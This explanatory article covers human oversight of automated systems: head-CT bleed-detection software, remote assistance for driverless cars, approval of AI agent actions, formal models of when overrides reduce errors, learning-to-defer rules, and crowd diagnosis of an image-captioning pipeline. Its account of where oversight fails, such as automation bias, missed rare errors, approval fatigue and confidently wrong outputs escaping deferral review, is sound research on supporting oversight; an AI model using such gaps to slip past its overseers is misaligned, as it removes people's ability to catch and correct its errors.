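# Human-machine hybrid systems for explaining AI failures and intervening in automated operations

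## What hybrid systems do: explaining failures and intervening

In a human-machine hybrid system, people and automation share the work of running, diagnosing or correcting an operation. Examples include a radiologist who reads brain scans alongside detection software, a remote assistant who advises driverless taxis, and an engineer who approves the commands of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Organizations keep people in these systems mainly because machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Someone then has to notice the failure, limit the damage and find the cause.

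Hybrid systems do two jobs, explaining failures and intervening in operations. Explaining a failure means finding out what went wrong, in which component and under what conditions. This can take weeks and draw on thousands of cases. Engineers do it before release, using test cases, or afterwards, using logs and complaints. In the Pandora project, for instance, crowd workers helped to diagnose software that writes image captions. Intervening means changing what the machine does, or what follows from its output, while the operation is still running. The person intervening deals with the case at hand, often with only seconds to act and incomplete information.

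Some hospitals use software alongside radiologists to look for bleeding inside the skull. The software analyzes a CT scan, a set of X-ray cross-sections of the head, marks suspect regions and can move urgent scans up the reading list. A radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month test of one such product at Geneva University Hospitals, in which the doctors reading the scans did not see the software's results. Of 2,153 emergency scans, 331 showed bleeding. The software missed 53 of these and raised 101 false alarms, so it was wrong on about 7% of scans. Residents, doctors still training in radiology, missed 12 bleeds. The comparison may slightly favor the residents, because the reference answer was the final report of a senior radiologist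 who had checked the resident's draft.

The pattern of errors matters more to people who use the software than the totals do. About half of the misses were subdural bleeds, which lie beneath the brain's tough outer membrane, and most of those were only 2 to 5 millimeters thick. The software caught 95% of cases with bleeding at several sites but only 69% of cases with bleeding at one, probably because one correct mark anywhere makes the whole scan positive. Thickened membrane accounted for 35 of the false alarms, and calcium deposits, blood vessels and image artifacts accounted for many of the rest. A radiologist can learn these patterns and look harder where the software is weak. But they describe version 1.0 of one product, and an update could make them obsolete.

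### Human oversight: definition, levels and layers

Intervening is part of human oversight, which the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The word "deliberate" excludes a bystander who happens to spot a mistake, because an organization has to assign the job and train someone for it. Having a person present is not enough for oversight to be effective; it must make harm less likely or less severe.

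Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of success, with head-CT software as one of their examples. In handover, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when a scan never reaches the server and the radiologist reads it unaided. Error detection means recognizing a bad output, such as a calcium deposit marked as a bleed, and deciding whether to override it, where overriding means replacing or canceling a machine's output or action. Synergy means that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone, which also requires the person to leave correct outputs unchanged.

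Synergy is possible only if the human and the machine make different mistakes. In Geneva, the software flagged six of the 12 bleeds that residents missed. Residents who used it perfectly could therefore have halved their misses, but they would also have had to dismiss 101 false alarms. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, which covers 682 patients with head injuries, reports that junior radiologists and software together had better detection than either alone. The balance between missed bleeds and false alarms varies with the setting. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* reports that, in scans taken after stroke treatment, the software missed 4% of bleeds and routine reports missed 8%, but the software's false-alarm rate was about four times as high. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study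 in which false alarms lengthened the median reading by more than a minute.

Oversight also has three layers, which differ in what the overseer acts on. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the output for one patient before it does harm. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists and safety staff look across many cases for changes in alert rates or clusters of overrides, and can have the software retrained, restricted or suspended. In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers hold the system to laws and contracts and can withdraw its certification. Most explaining happens in the systemic layer, because a drop in accuracy for one group of patients may not be visible in any single scan. For this to work, a radiologist who corrects a report should also pass the case on to the staff who review the system.

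### Forms of intervention

What a person can do in the moment depends on the order in which the human and the machine act. The main distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) is between a gate, where nothing happens until a person acts, and a switch, which lets a person change a process that otherwise runs by itself.

When an action needs prior approval, the machine proposes it and waits for a person to decide. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design for governing robots in which the approver sees the proposed action, its context, its risks and the reason for the request. The design lets designers require approval for every action or only for risky ones. The time available for the decision depends on how long the operation can pause.

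In monitoring with a veto, the machine starts an action, or announces that it is about to, and continues unless someone objects. The person watches a dashboard, camera feeds or a log and must object before the action takes effect, which may leave very little time. Silence counts as consent, so the record looks the same whether the overseer was attentive and satisfied or not paying attention.

In deferral, the machine selects which cases to hand to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a line of research called learning to defer, in which a model either acts or passes the case to an expert, and designers take the expert's accuracy into account. The expert can usually give each deferred case the time it needs because the system has not yet acted on it. However, the expert sees only deferred cases, so errors that the machine makes with high confidence go unreviewed.

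In a takeover, a person takes control from the machine while the operation is running. A driver can take the wheel unprompted, or the car can signal that the driver must take over, in which case the driver may have only seconds to look up and understand the road. UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules, therefore requires in its Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping that screens the driver is using for other activities shut off as soon as the car gives that signal. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a takeover by a remote operator, who drives the car continuously until the difficulty is past and then returns control to it.

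Remote assistance leaves control with the machine. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) defines the assistant's role as offering guidance without driving. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven driverless-car companies about the practice in February 2026, and his office published their replies. At Motional, the car typically stops, then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car follows it only if its own sensors show that the way is clear. At Waymo, an answer takes seconds, and the car often resolves the question before the answer arrives.

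The stop switch ends the whole operation. The person initiates the stop, needs to see only that something is wrong, and has until the harm occurs to act.

These forms overlap in practice. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff may, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, which is a takeover. All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office points to a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car that casts doubt on this. Scale also limits what assistants can see. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), around 70 assistants were on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, and they did not watch any car continuously. They depend on the car to detect that it needs help.

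Stopping an automated process has drawbacks. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and expensive, so they let a doubtful process run. Some truck drivers switch off an automatic braking aid near highway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that pauses the aid for a set time. On public roads, even a successful stop can cause problems. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses failed driverless cars that emergency crews had to disable by hand or get remote help with.

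Whether approval counts as oversight is disputed. Baum and Laux reserve the term for the switch. In their view, a person whose approval the process requires is part of the process, and one who clicks "approve" every time without judging oversees nothing. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, nonetheless treat the radiologist who signs each report as a real-time overseer. The two positions are compatible because one person can hold both roles, but someone who has to keep the work moving may lose the detachment needed to check it.

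### How the two jobs depend on each other

A person can override a machine well only if they can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Herrmann gives the example of a self-parking car about to roll over the roots of a tree. The driver can take the wheel without knowing why the car failed to avoid them, but the right intervention depends on the cause. If the camera is dirty, the car may miss other things as well, but if its designers never included tree roots among the obstacles, the rest of the maneuver is probably sound. Gaube and colleagues note that the overseer also needs the authority to act and an option that is workable in the time left.

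Explanation also depends on intervention, because each override provides data for explaining failures. Herrmann argues that frequent, similar interventions are a sign that the system itself needs changing. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined the pop-up warnings in patient records that staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, overrode in the first half of 2023. Overrides of one warning, about patients without the right isolation precautions for an infection, rose sharply in April. Dashboards showed the rise but not the reason, and technical staff found no fault in the warning's logic.

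Interviews supplied the explanation. The hospital group had ended universal masking at about that time. The designers had first built the warning for infection-control staff, but it went to bedside nurses, and those at the site with most of the overrides considered the matter outside their job. The team recommended sending it only to infection-control staff. The code had worked as written, so no test of the software alone would have found the problem, which was who received the warning and when.

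Driverless-car companies collect the same kind of data. Motional says that plans reviewed by its assistants can serve as training material, and that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in early 2026. These figures are shares, so they don't show how far the number of requests fell. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the companies disclosed how often assistants intervene.

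Both jobs suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into omission and commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission by missing a thin bleed because the software did not mark it, and an error of commission by reporting a calcium deposit as a bleed because the software did. Agreement with the machine is not in itself evidence of bias, since the radiologist may have looked carefully and reached the same answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore the machine when it is right.

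Automation bias does damage beyond the single case because errors that nobody overrides don't appear in the override log. Staff who look for patterns of failure therefore think the machine is better than it is. Long use may also make human judgment less independent of the machine. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the warning system's model, and who draws on that model even when overriding the system.

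### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether people in hybrid systems catch errors. Formal models calculate how accurate the machine and the person must be before overriding helps, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions. Case studies follow people as they diagnose an actual system. They show how people arrive at an explanation, but rarely how often such explanations are right. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers, can measure how often explanations are right, but usually on failures that are more clear-cut than those in daily operation. Controlled experiments give the best evidence on causes because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can change one condition at a time, but participants generally know that no patient or passenger will be harmed.

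Records from hospitals, courts and child-welfare agencies show what people do when the consequences are real, but they often lack a correct answer to compare with. For example, a log shows that a doctor rejected a warning and seldom whether the doctor was right. Operating data from AI agents and driverless cars can show how common interventions are, though companies choose what to publish. Accident investigators reconstruct what the person saw and did, sometimes second by second, so they come closest to explaining why an intervention failed. But they mostly study operations that ended badly, and seldom investigate overrides that prevented an accident.

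## Models of when a human override reduces errors

An overseer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. Oversight lowers the number of errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. As the machine improves and makes fewer mistakes, the overseer has to be better for oversight to reduce errors.

### The break-even condition

A basic model needs only three rates. The machine error rate, e, is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the machine's right outputs that the overseer changes into wrong ones. After review, the remaining errors are the machine errors that the overseer missed, e(1 − c), and the errors that the overseer introduced, (1 − e)f. Together they make up the combined error rate:

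E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without an overseer the error rate is simply e. Oversight therefore helps when the corrections, ec, exceed the new errors, (1 − e)f. Dividing both by ef gives the break-even condition:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one, which is 9 for a machine that errs 10% of the time and 49 for one that errs 2% of the time.

Suppose that an overseer corrects 50% of a machine's errors and spoils 3% of its right outputs. (These rates are illustrative; controlled experiments have measured real ones.) If the machine errs 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The overseer corrects 50 of them and spoils 27 of the 900 right outputs, which leaves 77 errors, or 7.7%. If the machine errs only 2% of the time, the same overseer corrects 10 errors and adds about 29, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%. The rate rises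 because the better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil. This overseer reduces errors only if the machine errs more than about 5.7% of the time.

An overseer who is less accurate than the machine can still help, but only by overriding selectively. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If each case has two possible answers and the doctors' errors are independent of DocBot's, a doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement corrects 80% of its errors but replaces 20% of its right answers with wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates is 4, below the 9 required by the break-even condition. The combined error rate is then 20%, the same as the doctors' without DocBot. To improve on the tool, the doctor has to accept its answer in most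 disagreements and override only on strong evidence.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights all errors equally, although some can do far more harm than others. With the 2% machine, oversight prevents 10 errors per 1,000 outputs and adds about 29. It is still worthwhile if the average error it prevents is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as the average error it adds. In reading head scans, a missed bleed can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to a second look, so a hospital could reasonably accept more total errors to miss fewer bleeds. It would also have to account for the overseer's working time, which the formula leaves out.

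A single catch rate also hides differences between cases. In the Geneva test of bleeding-detection software, residents missed 12 bleeds, six of which the software also missed. They found 89% of the bleeds that the software missed (47 of 53) and 98% of those that it found. Some bleeds are hard for both, so a person's overall accuracy overstates how well that person will catch the machine's errors.

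The most serious omission is the effect of the machine's reliability on the catch rate, the share of its failures that people detect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. The more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

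As a machine improves, false overrides do not fall enough to make up for the drop in errors the overseer catches. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. If a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, and its overseer catches 30% of its errors instead of 50% while still wrongly overriding 3% of correct outputs, the combined error rate falls only from 7.7% to 7.0%. The overseer, who used to reduce errors, now makes the result worse than the 6% the machine would achieve alone.

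### Sensitivity and threshold

The catch rate and the false override rate tend to rise and fall together, because a more suspicious overseer overrides more outputs, both right and wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments made on uncertain evidence, separates suspicion from skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight by treating an error in the machine's output as the signal. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error, which amounts to a threshold for how strong the evidence must seem before the overseer acts. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the overseer should have caught.

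Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formulas for checking an AI's work. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test of this skill, but the formulas are standard. In a task with two possible answers, where spotting an error is enough to correct it, sensitivity is

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the overseer with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%, d′ is 0 − (−1.88) = 1.88. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but doesn't change d′, which increases only with better information or greater skill.

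The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. The overseer should override when the evidence is at least β times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β = (1 − e)/e × (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error)

If the costs are equal, β equals the ratio in the break-even condition, which is 9 for the machine that errs 10% of the time and 49 for the one that errs 2% of the time. The break-even condition applies this ratio to the overseer's whole record, while the threshold applies it to each decision. The table shows the results if the overseer keeps a d′ of 1.88 and moves to the best threshold, assuming equal costs and normally distributed evidence with equal spread.

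| Machine error rate | Overseer's threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | original | 50% | 3% | 7.7% |
| 10% | best | 41% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 2% | original | 50% | 3% | 3.9% |
| 2% | best | 13% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

With the best threshold, oversight no longer does harm, but it does very little good with the 2% machine. The overseer corrects only about one error in eight and is right to leave the rest alone, because the evidence for them is too weak. A low catch rate is therefore not always a sign of negligence. However, if a missed error is roughly eight times as bad as a false override, the original threshold is about right for the 2% machine.

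An organization that measures only how many errors people catch cannot tell whether they are good at spotting errors or simply suspicious of everything. Peh and colleagues recommend including true but surprising statements in a test, so that candidates who reject everything odd lose marks. They also warn that small tests produce extreme results. Someone who catches four errors out of four has a measured rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite, so testers add half a case to the counts of both caught and missed errors and score the result as 4.5 out of 5. Total scores can also mislead, because two AI systems can leave their users equally accurate while leading them to make different kinds of errors, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out. A recommendation that matches the user's own impression can change how much evidence the user considers sufficient.

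Sensitivity depends partly on what the overseer can see. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. If the software gives a confidence score only after the radiologist has signed the report, the cue comes too late, and training will not help. If the score is on the screen but the radiologist does not know that it is unreliable for thin bleeds, the problem is interpretation.

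### Why people miss rare errors

Much of the evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices. Searchers may also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, and so never look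 at some targets.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens their expectation that the next image will be empty too. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in workplaces where overseers seldom learn the right answer. Small studies also found larger shifts than big ones, which may indicate publication bias, so the true average may be below 1.8.

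Signal detection theory recommends some of this shift, because a rare error justifies a stricter threshold. The shift becomes a problem when people set the threshold by how often errors occur and ignore the consequences of a wrong decision. Airport screeners should stay suspicious even though almost every bag is harmless, because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens each. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and on 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups. However, the participants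 judged their own attention, and the researchers did not control it, so the experiment cannot establish causation. If people miss rare errors because they have set the wrong threshold, an organization can try to change their expectations, but if their minds wander, shorter shifts and more varied work are more promising.

One way to change expectations is to insert known targets into the work. Airports do this by adding images of fictitious weapons to the on-screen images of passengers' bags, mainly to train and test staff. A planted-error test inserts known errors into an overseer's work to see how many the overseer catches. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared on 10% of the real screens. Adding 50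 screens with known targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets they found, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit did not carry over well to other targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on the letter that Becker and colleagues planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because planted targets drew people's gaze toward similar-looking items and did not make them inspect more of the screen. Planting familiar errors may therefore not help an organization's overseers find new ones. All of these experiments used images, and it is not known whether the results hold for people who check text or approve an AI agent's commands.

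### When a machine should hand over a case

Deferral can spare overseers long runs of correct outputs. The machine's decision to hand over a case comes down to comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the machine is right, L the cost of an error, h the probability that the human is wrong on this case, and a the cost of asking. If the machine acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it defers, the expected cost is hL + a. It should therefore defer when

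(1 − p)L > hL + a

Suppose that an error carries a loss of 100, the human errs 5% of the time, and asking the human carries a loss of 2. Deferring to the human then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 + 2 = 7. The machine's expected loss from acting alone falls below 7 when it is more than 93% confident, so it defers at 92% confidence, where the expected loss is 8, and acts at 94%, where it is 6.

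The reject option goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines for recognizing printed characters in the 1950s. It lets a classifier decline to answer when its chance of error exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) still uses Chow's rule as a reference point, proving that its own method of setting thresholds is equivalent. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits 2016 work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering the joint training of a predictor and the component that decides whether to hand over.

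A fixed penalty for handing over a case ignores who receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the penalty with that person's expected error, which can differ from case to case, and called this learning to defer. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the human's expected error is the same on every case. In their example, a machine is poor at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. With a fixed penalty, it would hand over all such cases. If the doctor is even worse at detecting this melanoma, the patient is better off with the machine's uncertain answer. They found that deferral improved accuracy and fairness, but they tested it with simulated decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain.

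Training a system to decide when to defer to a human is difficult because the training algorithm cannot work out from a count of mistakes which way to adjust the model. Engineers therefore minimize a substitute measure. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduces a consistent substitute, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. In the paper's example, a chest X-ray goes either to a classifier or to a radiologist. The system has only the X-ray, while the radiologist also has the patient's medical records. The system has to learn from samples of the radiologist's past decisions which kinds of X-ray the radiologist reads better than the classifier.

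A system that consults people also learns about them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers systems that learn while choosing among several experts, each with a fee. Consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. If the system always learns the outcome but sees an expert's answer only after paying for it, it can keep checking its own accuracy but learns little about experts it rarely consults.

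All of these rules rely on calibrated confidence, meaning that the machine should be right in 94% of the cases where it reports 94% confidence. If it is right in only 85% of them, acting has an expected loss of 15 in the example above, yet the machine acts when it should have requested human input at a loss of 7. An underconfident machine wastes the human's time. If it reports 90% but is right 97% of the time, it requests input at a loss of 7 to avoid an expected loss of 3. Engineers can correct a steady bias by comparing reported confidence with actual results. Adjusting the threshold does not help if the machine is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

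The human's error rate should be checked too, because deferred cases tend to be harder than average. If the person errs on 12% of them instead of 5%, the expected loss from deferring is 14, and the machine should act whenever it is more than 86% confident. At 92% confidence, it should therefore keep the case.

Ordinary review can also reduce errors if it is limited to doubtful cases. Suppose the machine that makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs flags 100 outputs as doubtful, including 12 of the errors. At the original rates of 50% and 3%, an overseer who reviews only the flagged outputs corrects six errors and adds about three. That leaves about 17 errors, compared with 20 without oversight and 39 if the overseer reviews everything. Errors are also more common in the flagged group, which should help the overseer stay alert. However, the eight errors outside that group go unreviewed.

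### The time condition

A correct override is useless if it comes too late. Measured from the start of the failure, the overseer has to meet this condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a car with automated steering begins to drift and will leave the road in three seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice, one second to decide and one second to steer back is half a second too late. If a warning let the driver notice in half a second, there would be half a second to spare. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* studies failures that occur without warning, and classifies them by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

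The time condition limits the catch rate. If an overseer recognizes 80% of errors but corrects only half of those in time, the effective catch rate is 40%. With a false override rate of 3% and no delays, this overseer would reduce total errors only if the machine erred more than 3.6% of the time. The delays raise that threshold to 7.0%, because they reduce the number of errors caught but not the number of false overrides. Response times also vary, so a driver who is fast enough on average may still be too slow in many failures.

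Designers can shorten the time an overseer needs to intervene or extend the time available. Alerts and clear displays help the overseer notice errors sooner. Requiring approval holds an action until someone has reviewed it, but this causes delay and approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. Making an action reversible allows more time for correction, since an overseer who finds a wrongly deleted file the next day can still restore it. Where harm follows within milliseconds and nobody can undo it, even an attentive person watching the system cannot prevent it.

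### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why automation tends to worsen the overseer's performance in these models. The essay deals mainly with industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. The operators then have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both tasks.

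Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people learn by controlling it and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant may still have the skills they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors will not. Even an expert needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over can't prepare this way, so decisions take longer when they need to be quick.

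Monitoring is hard because even motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens, as earlier research on vigilance had found. Automatic control can also conceal a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if the computer makes better decisions than the operator because it is faster or weighs more factors, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. In-Mind makes the same point about organizations that adopt AI because it may outperform people and then expect those people to know when it is wrong.

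Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practice on simulators. The reasoning drew on studies of operators, but Bainbridge did not measure how much these remedies would improve catch rates. The argument still explains why c falls as e falls, which the break-even formula alone does not.

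### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) argues that a human overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if four conditions hold. For example, a worker supervising a factory robot needs causal power, such as a stop button that works. The worker also needs epistemic access, which means knowing that the robot is about to hit someone and that the button will prevent it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which a worker may lose through exhaustion or boredom. Finally, the worker needs fitting intentions, which here means wanting to prevent the injury more than to keep the production line moving. According to the paper, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility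 plus fitting intentions.

These conditions identify causes of failure that the error rates only summarize. A low catch rate might mean that the overseer could not see the error, could not correct it, was too tired, or did not care, and each cause needs a different remedy. The overseer's intentions also affect the threshold. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make overseers more careful, but that those who must file a report after every override may accept outputs they would otherwise have changed. A hiring manager who also has to check the software for unfairness may hesitate to invite candidates it ranked low, because the manager's main job is to find the strongest applicants.

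The account is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is sufficient, since this varies with the setting. Where people can count errors and agree on how harmful they are, the break-even condition sets a minimum for the overseer's knowledge, which is insufficient if the resulting overrides do more harm than good. The condition is less helpful where oversight is meant to protect rights or give people someone to appeal to.

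Sterz and colleagues give examples of measures that can help overseers meet the four conditions. Training can include examples of the machine's errors. An interface can let overseers slow the system down or see more information. Overseers can form their own judgment before they see the machine's output. A system can also narrow the choice through conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it; otherwise a person picks from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who chose from such sets made more accurate decisions on certain tasks.

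*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on answers where they expected the AI to be weak. Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on what makes jobs motivating to derive 12 recommendations for interfaces. The workshops did not test whether the resulting designs help overseers catch more errors.

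Gaube and colleagues are more cautious about design, noting that explaining an AI's output does not guarantee that people will understand it or intervene reliably, and that productivity targets can reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly. A better interface will not help much if the employer gives overseers too little time to review each case, such as 15 seconds.

Design improvements must also keep up with gains in the machine's accuracy. For a machine that errs 0.2% of the time, the break-even ratio is 499. An overseer who catches half of its errors must then spoil no more than about one in 1,000 right outputs, which requires a d′ of about 3.1 instead of 1.88. If interfaces and training cannot raise sensitivity that far, the organization can still limit review to doubtful cases or to those where a missed error would do far more harm than a false override.

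## Case studies of people diagnosing failures in machine-learning pipelines

An organization can limit review to doubtful cases only if it knows where its machine tends to fail. This is hard to find out when the system is a pipeline, a chain of learned components that pass their results along, because an error in the final output may have started in any of them. Two papers from 2017 and 2018, by a team based mainly at Microsoft Research, describe in detail how people can diagnose such failures. The team used crowd workers, who do short online tasks for a few cents per task, to diagnose an image-captioning system built in 2015. Current models write better captions and usually have no separate stages of this kind, so the system's error rates are out of date, but the studies remain useful because they measured what people added to the diagnosis.

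### Why blame is hard to assign

The captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) has three components. A visual detector with a vocabulary of 1,000 words lists those that may describe the photograph and scores each one. A language model combines the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the photograph. A reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and selects one as the caption.

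One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model had put the word into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. All three components contributed to the error, and testing them separately would not show how much each contributed, a problem Nushi and colleagues call entanglement.

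Repairing a component can also make the caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". After the list was corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead. Engineers sometimes tune later components to compensate for faults in earlier ones, so removing a fault can cause new errors in the later ones.

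Caption quality is also a matter of degree. A caption can be accurate but vague, or name the right objects and the wrong activity. Often every component is partly right, so engineers cannot simply trace a failure to the first component that gave a wrong answer.

### Simulating repairs with crowd workers

Nushi and colleagues therefore asked how much the captions would improve if a given component worked better. Building a better component to find out would take a lot of engineering, but people can imitate one by correcting its output by hand. The method has four steps:

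1. Crowd workers rate the system's current captions.
2. Workers correct the output of one component.
3. The researchers feed the corrected output back into the system and run the rest of the pipeline.
4. Workers rate the new captions.

To repair several components together, the researchers repeat the second and third steps for each successive component in the pipeline, so that workers correct the output it produces from the repaired input.

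Each task matched the component's job. For the detector, workers looked at the photograph and added or removed objects and activities in the detector's output. For the language model, they marked sentences that made no sense or read badly, without seeing the photograph, because the model had no access to it. For the reranker, they saw the photograph with its ten top-ranked captions in random order and chose up to three. Several workers did each task, and the majority decided the result.

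The study covered 1,000 photographs. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it at least four points out of five.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Maximum cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Rating the captions cost another $250, bringing the total to $1,850. The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Almost half the money went to repairing the language model, which added only 1.5 percentage points because most badly worded captions also had other faults.

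The reranker's lead is partly due to the design of the task. Workers chose the best of ten captions, and workers from the same platform then rated the chosen captions, so high ratings were likely. The reranker is also the last component, so no later one could undo its improvements. It still could not fix every caption, because for 19% of the photographs most workers found none of the ten suitable.

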